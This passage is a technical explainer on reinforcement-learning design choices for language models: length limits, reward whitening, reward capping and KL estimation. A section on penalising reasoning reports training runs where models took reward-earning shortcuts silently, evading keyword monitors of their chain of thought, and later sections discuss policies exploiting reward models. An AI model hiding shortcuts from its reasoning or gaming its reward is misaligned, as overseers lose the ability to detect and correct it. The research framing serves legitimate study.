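The first term improves the answers that finish, and the second makes finishing more likely. With filtering, only finished responses contribute, each multiplied by its reward minus a baseline b. The average update becomes

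q · ∇m + (m − b) · ∇q.

If b is the average over finished responses only, it equals m, and the second term vanishes. If b is the average over the whole group, with cut-off responses counted as 0, it equals q · m, and the second term shrinks to (1 − q) · m · ∇q. Suppose 80% of responses finish and half of those are correct. The weight on finishing is then 0.5 without filtering, 0.1 with filtering and the whole-group baseline, and 0 with filtering and the finished-only baseline. (The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.)

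Filtering therefore stops the training from penalizing sound reasoning for its length, but it also removes most or all of the incentive to finish. It even creates an incentive not to finish when the answer would be wrong. A wrong answer has a negative advantage, while a response that runs into the limit has no effect on the update, so a policy can raise m by running into the limit whenever it would otherwise answer wrongly. The update is biased with respect to the expected reward, which violates assumption 5.

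A graded penalty restores some of the incentive. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes *DAPO*'s penalty as starting once a response passes a threshold length and growing with every further token. A minimum keeps the penalty from wiping out the reward. If the threshold is 8,000 tokens and the penalty is 0.1 per thousand tokens beyond it, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens earns 0.8. With a simple limit at 10,000 tokens, the same answer would earn 1, and one a single token longer would earn 0. Sampling noise can easily decide which side of the limit an answer falls on, but under the graded penalty both answers earn nearly the same reward.

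The graded penalty makes a preference for shorter answers an explicit part of the reward, so developers can decide whether they want it, and not all do. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long reasoning, uses *DAPO*'s removal of the KL penalty, its averaging of the loss over tokens and its selection of prompts, but doesn't list the length penalty among the changes it adopts.

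The length limit also affects which prompts are used in training. *DAPO* drops a prompt when its sampled responses are all correct or all wrong, because their advantages are then all zero. If the limit cuts off every response that would have reached the right answer, *DAPO* drops the prompt as if it were too hard for the model. Training then loses some of the problems that need the longest reasoning.

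### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a training program must also specify which parts to score. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn reward without properly doing the task. The penalty was meant for the model's solutions but was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

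Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

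These figures imply that the model's language changed much more than its openness about individual shortcuts. Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the telltale features did. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 open and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 open and 46 silent). Open shortcuts would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

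The formula for the optimal policy shows why a penalty on the reasoning has this effect. Suppose the reference policy takes no shortcut 60% of the time, takes one openly 36% of the time and takes one silently 4% of the time. The reward is 1 for a shortcut and 0 otherwise, the penalty is 1, and β is 1. If the penalty applies to every shortcut, all three options have a net reward of 0 and the policy doesn't change. If it applies only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut, silent shortcuts keep their reward of 1. The optimal policy then takes them 10% of the time, and the total share of shortcuts rises from 40% to 44%. Without any penalty the total would be 64%, so the misplaced penalty still reduces shortcuts overall, but only by cancelling the reward for open ones. As with the flipped sign, this can happen even when all six assumptions hold.

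In a comparable Google run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although two comparable runs are weaker evidence than repeated runs that differ only in this respect. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Other developers have made similar mistakes with less visible results. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, accidentally graded the written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,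 explains in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that the language models used to score transcripts had access to the reasoning. It adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

The two results are compatible because a grader that sees the reasoning puts pressure on it only to the extent that the reasoning affects the score. An admission in the reasoning may have little effect on the score when the grader is checking whether an answer is correct, but it will always trigger a penalty designed to detect shortcuts. OpenAI expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less reliable, and it still aims to keep the reasoning out of the reward. It discovered the accidental grading only after releasing the affected models, when it built an automated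 system to search for it.

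## Whitening rewards: a rescaling that can penalise length

Most RLHF programs rescale response scores before using them. A common method is whitening, which subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. Its effect depends on whether the program has already added the KL penalty, and on whether it whitens values for whole responses or for single tokens.

### Shifting and dividing the reward

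According to assumption 2, only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter. To prove this, add a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y) + c(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = J(π) + E[c(x)].

The prompt distribution doesn't depend on the policy, so the last term is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. This holds even for a network that cannot reach the theoretical optimum. In the formula for the optimum, the numerator and Z(x) both gain a factor of exp(c(x)/β), which cancels.

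Division is different. A program that divides the reward by s and then subtracts the KL penalty maximises the average of

r/s − β · log(π/π_ref) = (1/s) · [r − sβ · log(π/π_ref)].

The factor 1/s in front of the brackets does not affect which policy is best, so dividing the reward by s is the same as multiplying β by s. A program that instead subtracts the penalty before dividing maximises the average of (1/s) · [r − β · log(π/π_ref)], which leaves β unchanged.

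In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the better response 88% of the time. Dividing the rewards by 2 before subtracting the penalty lowers this to 73%, the same as with β = 1, while dividing after the subtraction leaves it at 88%.

In its 2019 system, OpenAI deliberately rescaled the reward model's scores to unit variance before applying the penalty, a step Huang and colleagues trace in their 2023 account of the code. This gives β the same meaning for every reward model, because a β of 0.15 always sets the same penalty strength relative to the spread of the scores.

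The 2024 reproduction of the summarisation system centred the scores but did not rescale them. On validation data, Huang and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.66, 1.36 and 1.91 for the 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B reward models. They used β = 0.05 for all three, so relative to the spread of scores, the KL penalty was about 40% stronger for the 2.8B model than for the 6.9B model. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because human comparisons fix the unit of the reward, and a wider spread may mean that the reward model tells good summaries from bad ones more confidently. Dividing by the spread would discard that information.

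### A constant on every token

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens rewards during PPO. At that stage, each token's reward is −β times its log-ratio between policy and reference, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Because the KL penalty is already included, dividing by the standard deviation cannot change its weight relative to the score.

However, the whitening function adds the mean back after dividing. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all token rewards in the minibatch, the reward r_t of a token becomes

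(r_t − m)/s + m = r_t/s + m · (1 − 1/s).

The second term is the same for every token, so a response of T tokens receives it T times. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding tokens and rewarding whole responses are equivalent when later rewards count in full, that is, when the discount factor is 1. Both OpenAI's code and the 2024 reproduction use that value. The token constants therefore add up to a term proportional to the response's length. Unlike c(x), this term differs between responses to the same prompt.

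Take two responses of 4 and 8 tokens that each score 1 at the last token and 0 before it, and ignore the KL penalty. The 12 token rewards have a mean of 0.167 and a standard deviation of 0.373. Whitening turns each score of 1 into 1/0.373 = 2.68 and adds 0.167 × (1 − 2.68) = −0.281 to every token. The totals are

4 tokens: 2.68 − 4 × 0.281 = 1.56

8 tokens: 2.68 − 8 × 0.281 = 0.44.

The two responses were equally good before whitening, and now the shorter one has more than three times the reward of the longer one.

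Multiplying the whitened total by s expresses the effect in the original units. If R is the response's total reward including the KL penalty, the result is

R − T · m · (1 − s).

So whitening penalises each token by m(1 − s), or 0.105 in the example. With β = 0.05, and a reference policy that produces the two responses equally often, the optimal policy would write the shorter one about 4,300 times as often as the longer. That figure assumes that m and s stay fixed, but the program recomputes them for every minibatch, so the per-token penalty changes during training and the run has no single objective.

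Adding the mean back reduces the length penalty. Without that step, the penalty would be the full m per token, which is 0.167 in the example. Dividing by s without subtracting the mean would avoid the length term, and both responses would receive 2.68.

None of this mattered in the 2019 style tasks because OpenAI's code always sampled 24 tokens, continuing even past an EOS token. Every response therefore received the same 24 constants, and their sum cancelled like any other c(x). The same whitening function can change the objective when another program applies it to responses of varying length.

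### When whitening favours longer responses

The per-token penalty m(1 − s) is positive when the mean reward m is positive and the standard deviation s is below 1, so whitening penalises longer responses. If only one of these conditions fails, the penalty becomes negative and whitening rewards the policy for every extra token. If both fail, whitening penalises longer responses again.

For typical RLHF rewards, nearly all of the variation comes from the scores at the final tokens. If all responses have T tokens and the same score, s is below 1 when the score's absolute value is below about √T. The threshold is 5.6 for summaries of 30 tokens and 32 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues show a summary with a score of 4.50. In a batch of 30-token summaries with that score, the penalty would be 0.029 per token, so ten extra tokens would have to raise the score by 0.29 to offset it.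 The manual for Hugging Face's PPO trainer shows two summaries from a 1B model with scores of 3.9 and 6.8, on either side of the 30-token threshold, so the penalty could plausibly become a bonus as scores rise within a run.

The per-token effect could also change early on. If every 30-token summary in a batch scored −3.4, as the fine-tuned model's summary of the Reddit relationship post did, whitening would add a reward of about 0.044 for each extra token.

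In RLVR, responses are long and rewards are small, so the standard deviation of token rewards is close to zero and the penalty is close to its maximum of m per token. Suppose half of a batch of 1,000-token answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0. Each token is then penalised by about 0.0005. A correct answer of 3,000 tokens would total −0.47, barely more than the −0.49 of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens.

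All these figures assume that the program ignores padding. The whitening function in both of Huang and colleagues' accounts has no argument for a padding mask. It computes the mean and variance of every number it receives, so the surrounding code has to deal with padding. Applied to the example, with both responses padded to 8 tokens, the possibilities are:

| Treatment of padding | Total for 4 tokens | Total for 8 tokens |
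|---|---|---|
| Left out of the statistics and the totals | 1.56 | 0.44 |
| Counted in the statistics, left out of the totals | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| Counted in both | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, padding tokens also receive the constant, so every response receives it the same number of times and the length term disappears. A bug in the handling of padding would therefore hide the bias against longer responses.

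The 2023 account also warns about a smaller discrepancy. TensorFlow computes the variance by dividing by n, whereas PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default. This changes the standard deviation by 6% for the nine numbers in the account's test, but the difference is negligible for the thousands of token rewards in a real batch.

### The effect on summaries

In the 2024 reproduction, which used RLHF with a learned reward model, Huang and colleagues trained models with and without reward whitening and again used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The models trained with whitening produced shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions performed about equally well.

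Length therefore seems to account for most of the drop in preference rate. In these experiments, GPT-3.5 chose a PPO model's summaries more often the longer they were. Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may be biased towards longer summaries, or that longer summaries may really be better. If GPT-3.5 is biased, the preference rate overstates the harm done by whitening.

The experiment does not establish why the summaries became shorter, and Huang and colleagues do not propose an explanation. One possible explanation is that whitening adds a penalty for every token when the mean reward is positive and the standard deviation is below 1. This is an inference from the formula, and it fails if the program counted padding in both the statistics and the totals.

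Weaker learning could instead explain the shorter summaries. PPO generally made summaries longer than the fine-tuned model's, so a run that learned less would have lengthened them less. But PPO models also beat the fine-tuned models at every length, so a run that had learned much less should also have done worse in the comparison at equal length. Inaccurate advantage estimates at the start of training are another possible explanation. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so it initially predicts rewards on the original scale, but whitening changes that scale.

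A run that divides rewards by s without subtracting or restoring a mean would distinguish these explanations. The summaries should return to their usual length if the token constant is responsible, but stay short if the change of scale is. Hugging Face's PPO trainer still offers reward whitening but leaves it off by default.

### Whitening advantages instead

Most programs also whiten advantages. OpenAI's 2019 code does so right after whitening the rewards, but restores the mean only for the rewards. Subtracting a constant from every token's advantage doesn't create a length term. Suppose the policy can end its response now or write one more word first. A constant in the rewards counts once if the policy ends now and twice if it continues, so it affects the choice. Subtracting a constant from the advantages shifts both options equally, so the constant acts as a baseline and contributes nothing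 to the gradient on average.

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation also cancels most of the effect of dividing the rewards earlier. If the value model has adjusted to the whitened rewards, dividing all rewards by s divides all advantages by s as well, and whitening the advantages removes that factor. The main remaining effect of reward whitening on the policy's update is the length term, which appears to be unintended.

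The training library verl whitens the advantages with a mask, so only response tokens affect the mean and variance. It computes the value model's targets before whitening, so the value model continues to predict rewards on their original scale.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses whole-batch whitening to avoid needing a value model. In the basic version, the policy writes one response per prompt. Each token's advantage is the response's reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. The method then subtracts the mean over the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because the KL penalty is already in the advantage, the division scales it and the reward equally, so β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

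A large batch also reduces the effect of including each response in its own baseline. This shrinks the average update to 3/4 of its proper size in a group of four, but only to 1,023/1,024 in a batch of 1,024. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument about the standard deviation, which approaches a constant as the batch grows. GRPO doesn't get this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of a small group.

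The batch mean is a cruder baseline than a per-prompt mean, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not fix a zero point for each prompt. For example, the human-written summaries of the two Reddit posts discussed earlier have scores three points apart, and a batch-wide baseline treats one summary as much better than the other. The error averages out across many samples, so assumption 5 still holds approximately, but individual updates are noisier.

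Hu and colleagues tested the basic version on chat with a learned reward model, trained on about 700,000 human preferences, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score on Chat-Arena-Hard | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO (baseline from the other responses) | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

With GRPO, the KL divergence rose much faster, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model. But the methods also differ in the number of responses per prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

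Their RLVR experiments favour whole-batch normalisation more clearly. On logic puzzles, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7, and its lead was largest on the hardest puzzles. After training on only 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of them and none of the following year's, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5% respectively. Because 2.5% is still very low, this result mainly shows that GRPO memorised the training problems faster.

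For tasks that require several steps of tool use, Hu and colleagues recommend a second version. It samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation, s, and adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term. On five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 24.1%, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO. But because this version divides the reward before adding the penalty, the effective β is the stated β multiplied by s. With rewards of 0 and 1, and large groups that each have a 50% success rate, s is 0.5. If the success rate rises to 95%, s falls to 0.22, and the KL penalty becomes less than half as strong relative to the reward, even though the stated β is unchanged.

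Hu and colleagues report that the basic version works best when wrong answers earn −1 rather than 0. Without a KL penalty, whitening should make the two schemes identical, because rewards of −1 and 1 are rewards of 0 and 1 doubled and shifted. With the penalty inside the advantage, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Any benefit of the −1 should therefore come from the weaker penalty, or from a step that treats the two schemes differently, such as capping the rewards. Someone who prefers 0 and 1 could try halving β instead.

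It is unclear how much PPO needs advantage whitening. Brown and colleagues note that Hugging Face uses it in its PPO code and describes it as important. Their own algorithm, which trains the policy by regression on estimated future rewards, has no equivalent step, yet it reached about the same reward as PPO in RLHF runs with 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue. The two algorithms differ in too many other ways for this to count as an ablation, and Brown and colleagues think some form of whitening might improve theirs too.

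### What remains after Adam

Adam already removes part of the scale problem. If all gradients double, the numerator and denominator of its step both double, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of the constant ε. Multiplying the rewards and the KL penalty by the same fixed number therefore barely changes the updates.

Whitening still matters when the scale varies from batch to batch, because Adam adapts slowly. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a batch with a gradient ten times larger than normal moves the weights, in total over the following steps, about 9.5 times as far as an ordinary batch. Whitening the advantages brings each batch to a similar scale before Adam processes it.

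The scale also matters when gradients are as small as Adam's ε, which Huang and colleagues set to 10⁻⁵. A weight with a steady gradient of that size moves by half the learning rate per step, but it moves by 91% of the learning rate if the advantages are ten times larger. The scale matters too if the loss has several parts, such as a separate KL penalty or a value loss for a shared network, because Adam rescales only their sum. Whitening the advantages then changes how much the reward counts relative to the other parts.

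Equalising batches has a drawback when a batch contains little information. If 1,023 of 1,024 answers in an RLVR batch are marked correct, whitening gives the one marked wrong an advantage of −32 and each of the others 0.03, whereas every advantage is 1 or −1 when half are marked correct. That one answer can dominate the update, even if the checker marked it wrong by mistake. Adam does not correct this because the large advantage applies to one response, not the whole batch.

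## Capping rewards: when clipping makes a guarantee hold

Whitening rescales a batch of rewards but cannot stop one extreme score from dominating it, so many programs also cap rewards. Assumption 3 is that rewards stay within fixed bounds or their errors have light tails, and a cap can make this true. If the assumption fails, the KL penalty may not limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

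### High reward at almost no KL cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). If rewards have a heavy tail under the reference policy, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit. If true quality has a light tail, a policy that close to the reference can't be much better than it, so nearly all the extra reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

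The proof raises the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t. Each of them is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most

(c/t) · log(1/p(t)),

where p(t) is the reference policy's probability of a reward above t. With a light tail such as p(t) = e^(−t), this bound equals c for every t. With a heavy tail such as p(t) = 1/t², it is 2c · log(t)/t, which shrinks towards zero. For c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, it is 0.003.

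A single faulty response can have the same effect. Suppose the reference policy produces it once in 100 million times, the reward model overrates it by 10,000, and rewards otherwise average zero. A new policy copies the reference policy 99% of the time and gives this response the other 1%. Its KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.138 − 0.010 ≈ 0.13.

The average reward rises by 100, although the responses are no better. If the program caps rewards at 5, the same change raises the average by at most 0.05.

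Whether the cap also protects the optimal policy depends on how other responses score. A cap of 5 is high relative to a β of 0.05, so it would not help if every other response scored 0. But it would help if the reference policy also wrote good responses that score 5 or more, say once in a thousand attempts. The cap would give them the same reward as the faulty response, so they would remain 100,000 times as common as the faulty one. A cap therefore works best at a level that good responses reach.

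The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics, as Kwa and colleagues note. Policy gradient methods use only sampled responses, and a run of a million episodes would probably never sample a response with a probability of one in 100 million.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a chat model is a realistic reference policy.

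Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also ran a search algorithm that altered tokens to raise Starling's score. The best string it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the example above, a divergence of 0.13 gave a gain of 100.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that open reward models still often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails artificially, training a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO on a learned reward and raising each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but stretches the extremes. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising as the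 policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

A second experiment left the reward model's scores unchanged but let the policy exploit the model. The code passed the policy's token IDs directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary and left out the prompt, so the policy could find strings that ordinary text would never contain. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell.

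Something similar can happen in ordinary RLHF. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the distribution of rewards kept its shape while PPO was stable and grew a long tail after the policy collapsed into fixed patterns. However, the theorem concerns the tail under the *reference* policy. A long tail after training shows that the policy exploited the reward model, but not that it could do so with negligible KL divergence. The later work therefore doesn't contradict the original measurements for ordinary text, but it gives less reason to trust them once a policy has drifted.

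Light tails aren't sufficient for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty improves true quality without limit if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they concede that independence seems to fail in practice. If the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling quality, selecting for ever higher scores returns middling responses, because a large error is more likely than an exceptional response. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that optimisation can even make quality arbitrarily bad when the worst responses have the heaviest-tailed errors, although errors average zero and have a small variance at every level of quality.

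### Three ways to bound a reward

A program can replace the reward r with a transformed reward u in several ways:

Hard cap: u = min(r, c)

Log-sigmoid: u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Sigmoid: u = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed the log-sigmoid version. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed the sigmoid version, averaged over one or more reference responses.

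All three change the optimum, which becomes π_ref · exp(u/β) / Z. Adjusting β can't undo this change, as it could if the reward were only divided by a constant. The hard cap erases every reward difference above c, including real ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses make up much of the result. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to make those gains larger or those losses smaller.

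A fixed cap also violates assumption 2. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt should change nothing, but with a cap at 5, it could make all responses to that prompt look equally good. Subtracting r_ref removes the problem. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, only the combination of subtracting r_ref and applying the log-sigmoid helped. Subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed zero point did worse than the raw reward.

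Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid from the goal of making the optimal policy proportional to π_ref · P(good)^(1/β), where a response is good if people would prefer it to the reference response. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref · exp(u/β), so the goal gives u = log P(good), which is log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. The sigmoid version uses P(good) itself as the reward, so it maximises the predicted win rate against the reference responses, minus the KL penalty. A developer might deliberately choose either objective.

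The next table compares two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, and shows how strongly each optimal policy favours the better one when β = 1. The first column gives the two responses' predicted chances of beating the reference response. The hard cap is 3 points above the reference response's score.

| Chance of beating the reference response | Raw reward | Hard cap | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
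|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% against 1% | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 1.01 times |
| 50% against 90% | 9 times | 9 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 99% against 99.9% | 10 times | equal | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

Wang and colleagues justify their transform by the case in the last row, where both responses are so good that a reader would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. The two sigmoids differ in the first row. The log-sigmoid has no lower bound and keeps a strong incentive to improve very bad responses, whereas the sigmoid gives them all almost the same value.

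Bounded rewards are also easier to combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and another has 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. The sum of log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced response, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and its product is 1.8 times as large. *FLOORA* (2026), which trains language models for architectural design, shows the risk of adding an unbounded score to bounded ones. In GRPO runs with three seeds, the unnormalised learned reward ended near 29, while geometric correctness, which a program scores from 0 to 1, reached only 0.38. With moderate normalisation, the program-checked rewards were consistently high.

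### Ablations from 2023 to 2026

The early evidence on clipping in RLHF came from Zheng and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with PPO on a learned reward. They whitened the reward and clipped the result to between −δ and δ. Dividing by the standard deviation alone did not prevent collapse. Clipping made training more stable, but even with δ = 0.3 the policy's statistics kept drifting upwards, which suggested a later collapse. Looser clipping raised rewards but did not improve human ratings.

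They also tested combinations of techniques, and two converged. One divided rewards by their standard deviation and clipped the value model's updates. The other normalised and clipped both rewards and advantages, without value clipping. They advised against mixing the two approaches, yet their final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips rewards and also clips the value loss. It includes a value model trained in advance and a KL penalty, which they found necessary for lasting stability. The ablation is therefore a useful record of what they tried, but it doesn't identify one correct combination. It used a single model size and a subset of the data, and the team stopped runs before they reached their best results.

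Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of the log-sigmoid reward and the raw reward. They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, varied the KL penalty, and evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates at every KL distance under both evaluations. It also reduced shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Comparing at equal KL distance matters because the transform shrinks rewards, which by itself makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

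Fu and colleagues tested more methods but kept the KL coefficient at 0.005. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on a learned reward. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts, against the model before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses. Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Mean length |
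|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Up to a shift and a rescaling, the clipped reward is the one Zheng and colleagues used, with δ = 1. It may have failed because its limits depend on a running mean, so they rise as the policy exploits the reward model. A fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce reward hacking in a separate test.

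The table doesn't establish that the sigmoid succeeds because of its shape. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is linear at any given moment, yet it came within four points of the sigmoid. Both methods compress rewards to between 0 and 1, which strengthens the fixed KL penalty relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw rewards. The near-zero win rates also come from checkpoints after a full epoch, when those runs had collapsed. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid does little for a run's best checkpoint and mainly widens the period in which it is safe to stop training.

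Theory supports this modest reading, because a reward range of 0 to 1 is far too wide, relative to a β of 0.005, to keep the optimal policy near the reference policy. The benefit must therefore come largely from how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues suggest that bounded rewards are easier for the value model to predict, which keeps the advantages stable.

Their later runs on dialogue data, with GPT-5-nano as judge, partly support this explanation. Under PPO with raw rewards, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero and that of Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed, while the sigmoid prevented both failures. Under GRPO, which has no value model, raw and sigmoid rewards differed less. Llama's win rate ended at about 52% with raw rewards and 62% with the sigmoid, and Qwen3-4B-Base's ended at 84% with raw rewards and 81% with the sigmoid. Direct preference optimization, which trains on human comparisons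 without a reward model, reached 74% on Llama. Two of the authors also judged 200 comparisons from a PPO run with the sigmoid. They preferred the trained model 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping made little difference. It learns a reward from expert solutions instead of human comparisons and uses it to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. The model solved 52% to 58% of problems on the first attempt across five clipping ranges, with no consistent trend, and 58% without clipping. Training also used a KL penalty and updated the reward model three times for every policy update, so the reward model could correct errors before the policy exploited them for long.

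### A bounded reward can still be wrong

A cap limits the size of an error but does not make the reward model accurate on unfamiliar text. Accuracy there depends on coverage, which is how well the reward model's training data represent the policy's responses. Tang and colleagues bound the reward error by C · √L. They measure coverage with the chi-squared divergence, so C² is the average, over the policy's responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the training data.

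Suppose the reward model in the earlier example was trained on the reference policy's responses. The faulty response gives L = 10,000² × 10⁻⁸ = 1. A policy that produces it 1% of the time has C ≈ 100, so the bound C√L is 100, the same as the false gain. Capping rewards at 5 leaves C unchanged but reduces √L to 0.0005, which lowers the bound to 0.05.

A cap at 5 has no effect when the reward model gives keyword-stuffed nonsense a 4 and it deserves −4. If the reference policy writes such text once in a million times and the trained policy learns to write nothing else, C is 1,000, √L is 0.008, and the average error is 8 points. Fu and colleagues show a real case from training with raw rewards, in which a model asked for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace strung technical and aerospace terms together into meaningless text.

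Errors can begin well below a typical cap. In the same experiments, the reward model's predicted chance that a response would beat the reference tracked the judge's verdicts only up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference's.

Bounded rewards and coverage are separate conditions in theoretical guarantees. The error bound in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) contains the factor (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1), where R bounds the reward models under consideration and C is a coverage coefficient. Lowering R from 5 to 1 reduces (1 + e^R)² about 1,600-fold but doesn't change C² + 1.

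Zhang and colleagues address coverage more directly by replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the average ratio π/π_ref over the policy's responses, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm, so rare but very large ratios raise the Rényi divergence much more. If the reward model's training data came from the reference policy, this divergence equals log C², and limiting it limits C. In the example, a limit of 0.13 would let the policy give the faulty response only about 4 times in 100,000, for a false gain of 0.37 instead of 100. In both of the team's experiments, the stronger or separate reward model's score levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of collapsing. But their guarantee assumes a fixed limit on the divergence, and the experiments used a penalty. Always giving the faulty response produces a divergence of 18.4 under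 either measure, so a large enough reward error can still outweigh the penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar responses. A KL penalty greatly improved policies that used the ordinary reward model but worsened those that used the pessimistic one.

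## Estimating the KL penalty, and where it enters the update

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference only if the program can estimate the divergence and reduce it. All programs estimate it from the tokens they sample, but they differ in the formula and in whether they subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. Some combinations of these choices apply no penalty, and one can push the policy away from the reference.

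### Two estimates with the right average

For a sampled token, let r be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy, so r = π_ref/π. (Rewards are written as R from here on.) Most programs use one of two estimators:

K1 = log(π/π_ref) = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

The average of K1 over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence by definition. K3 adds r − 1, which averages zero because

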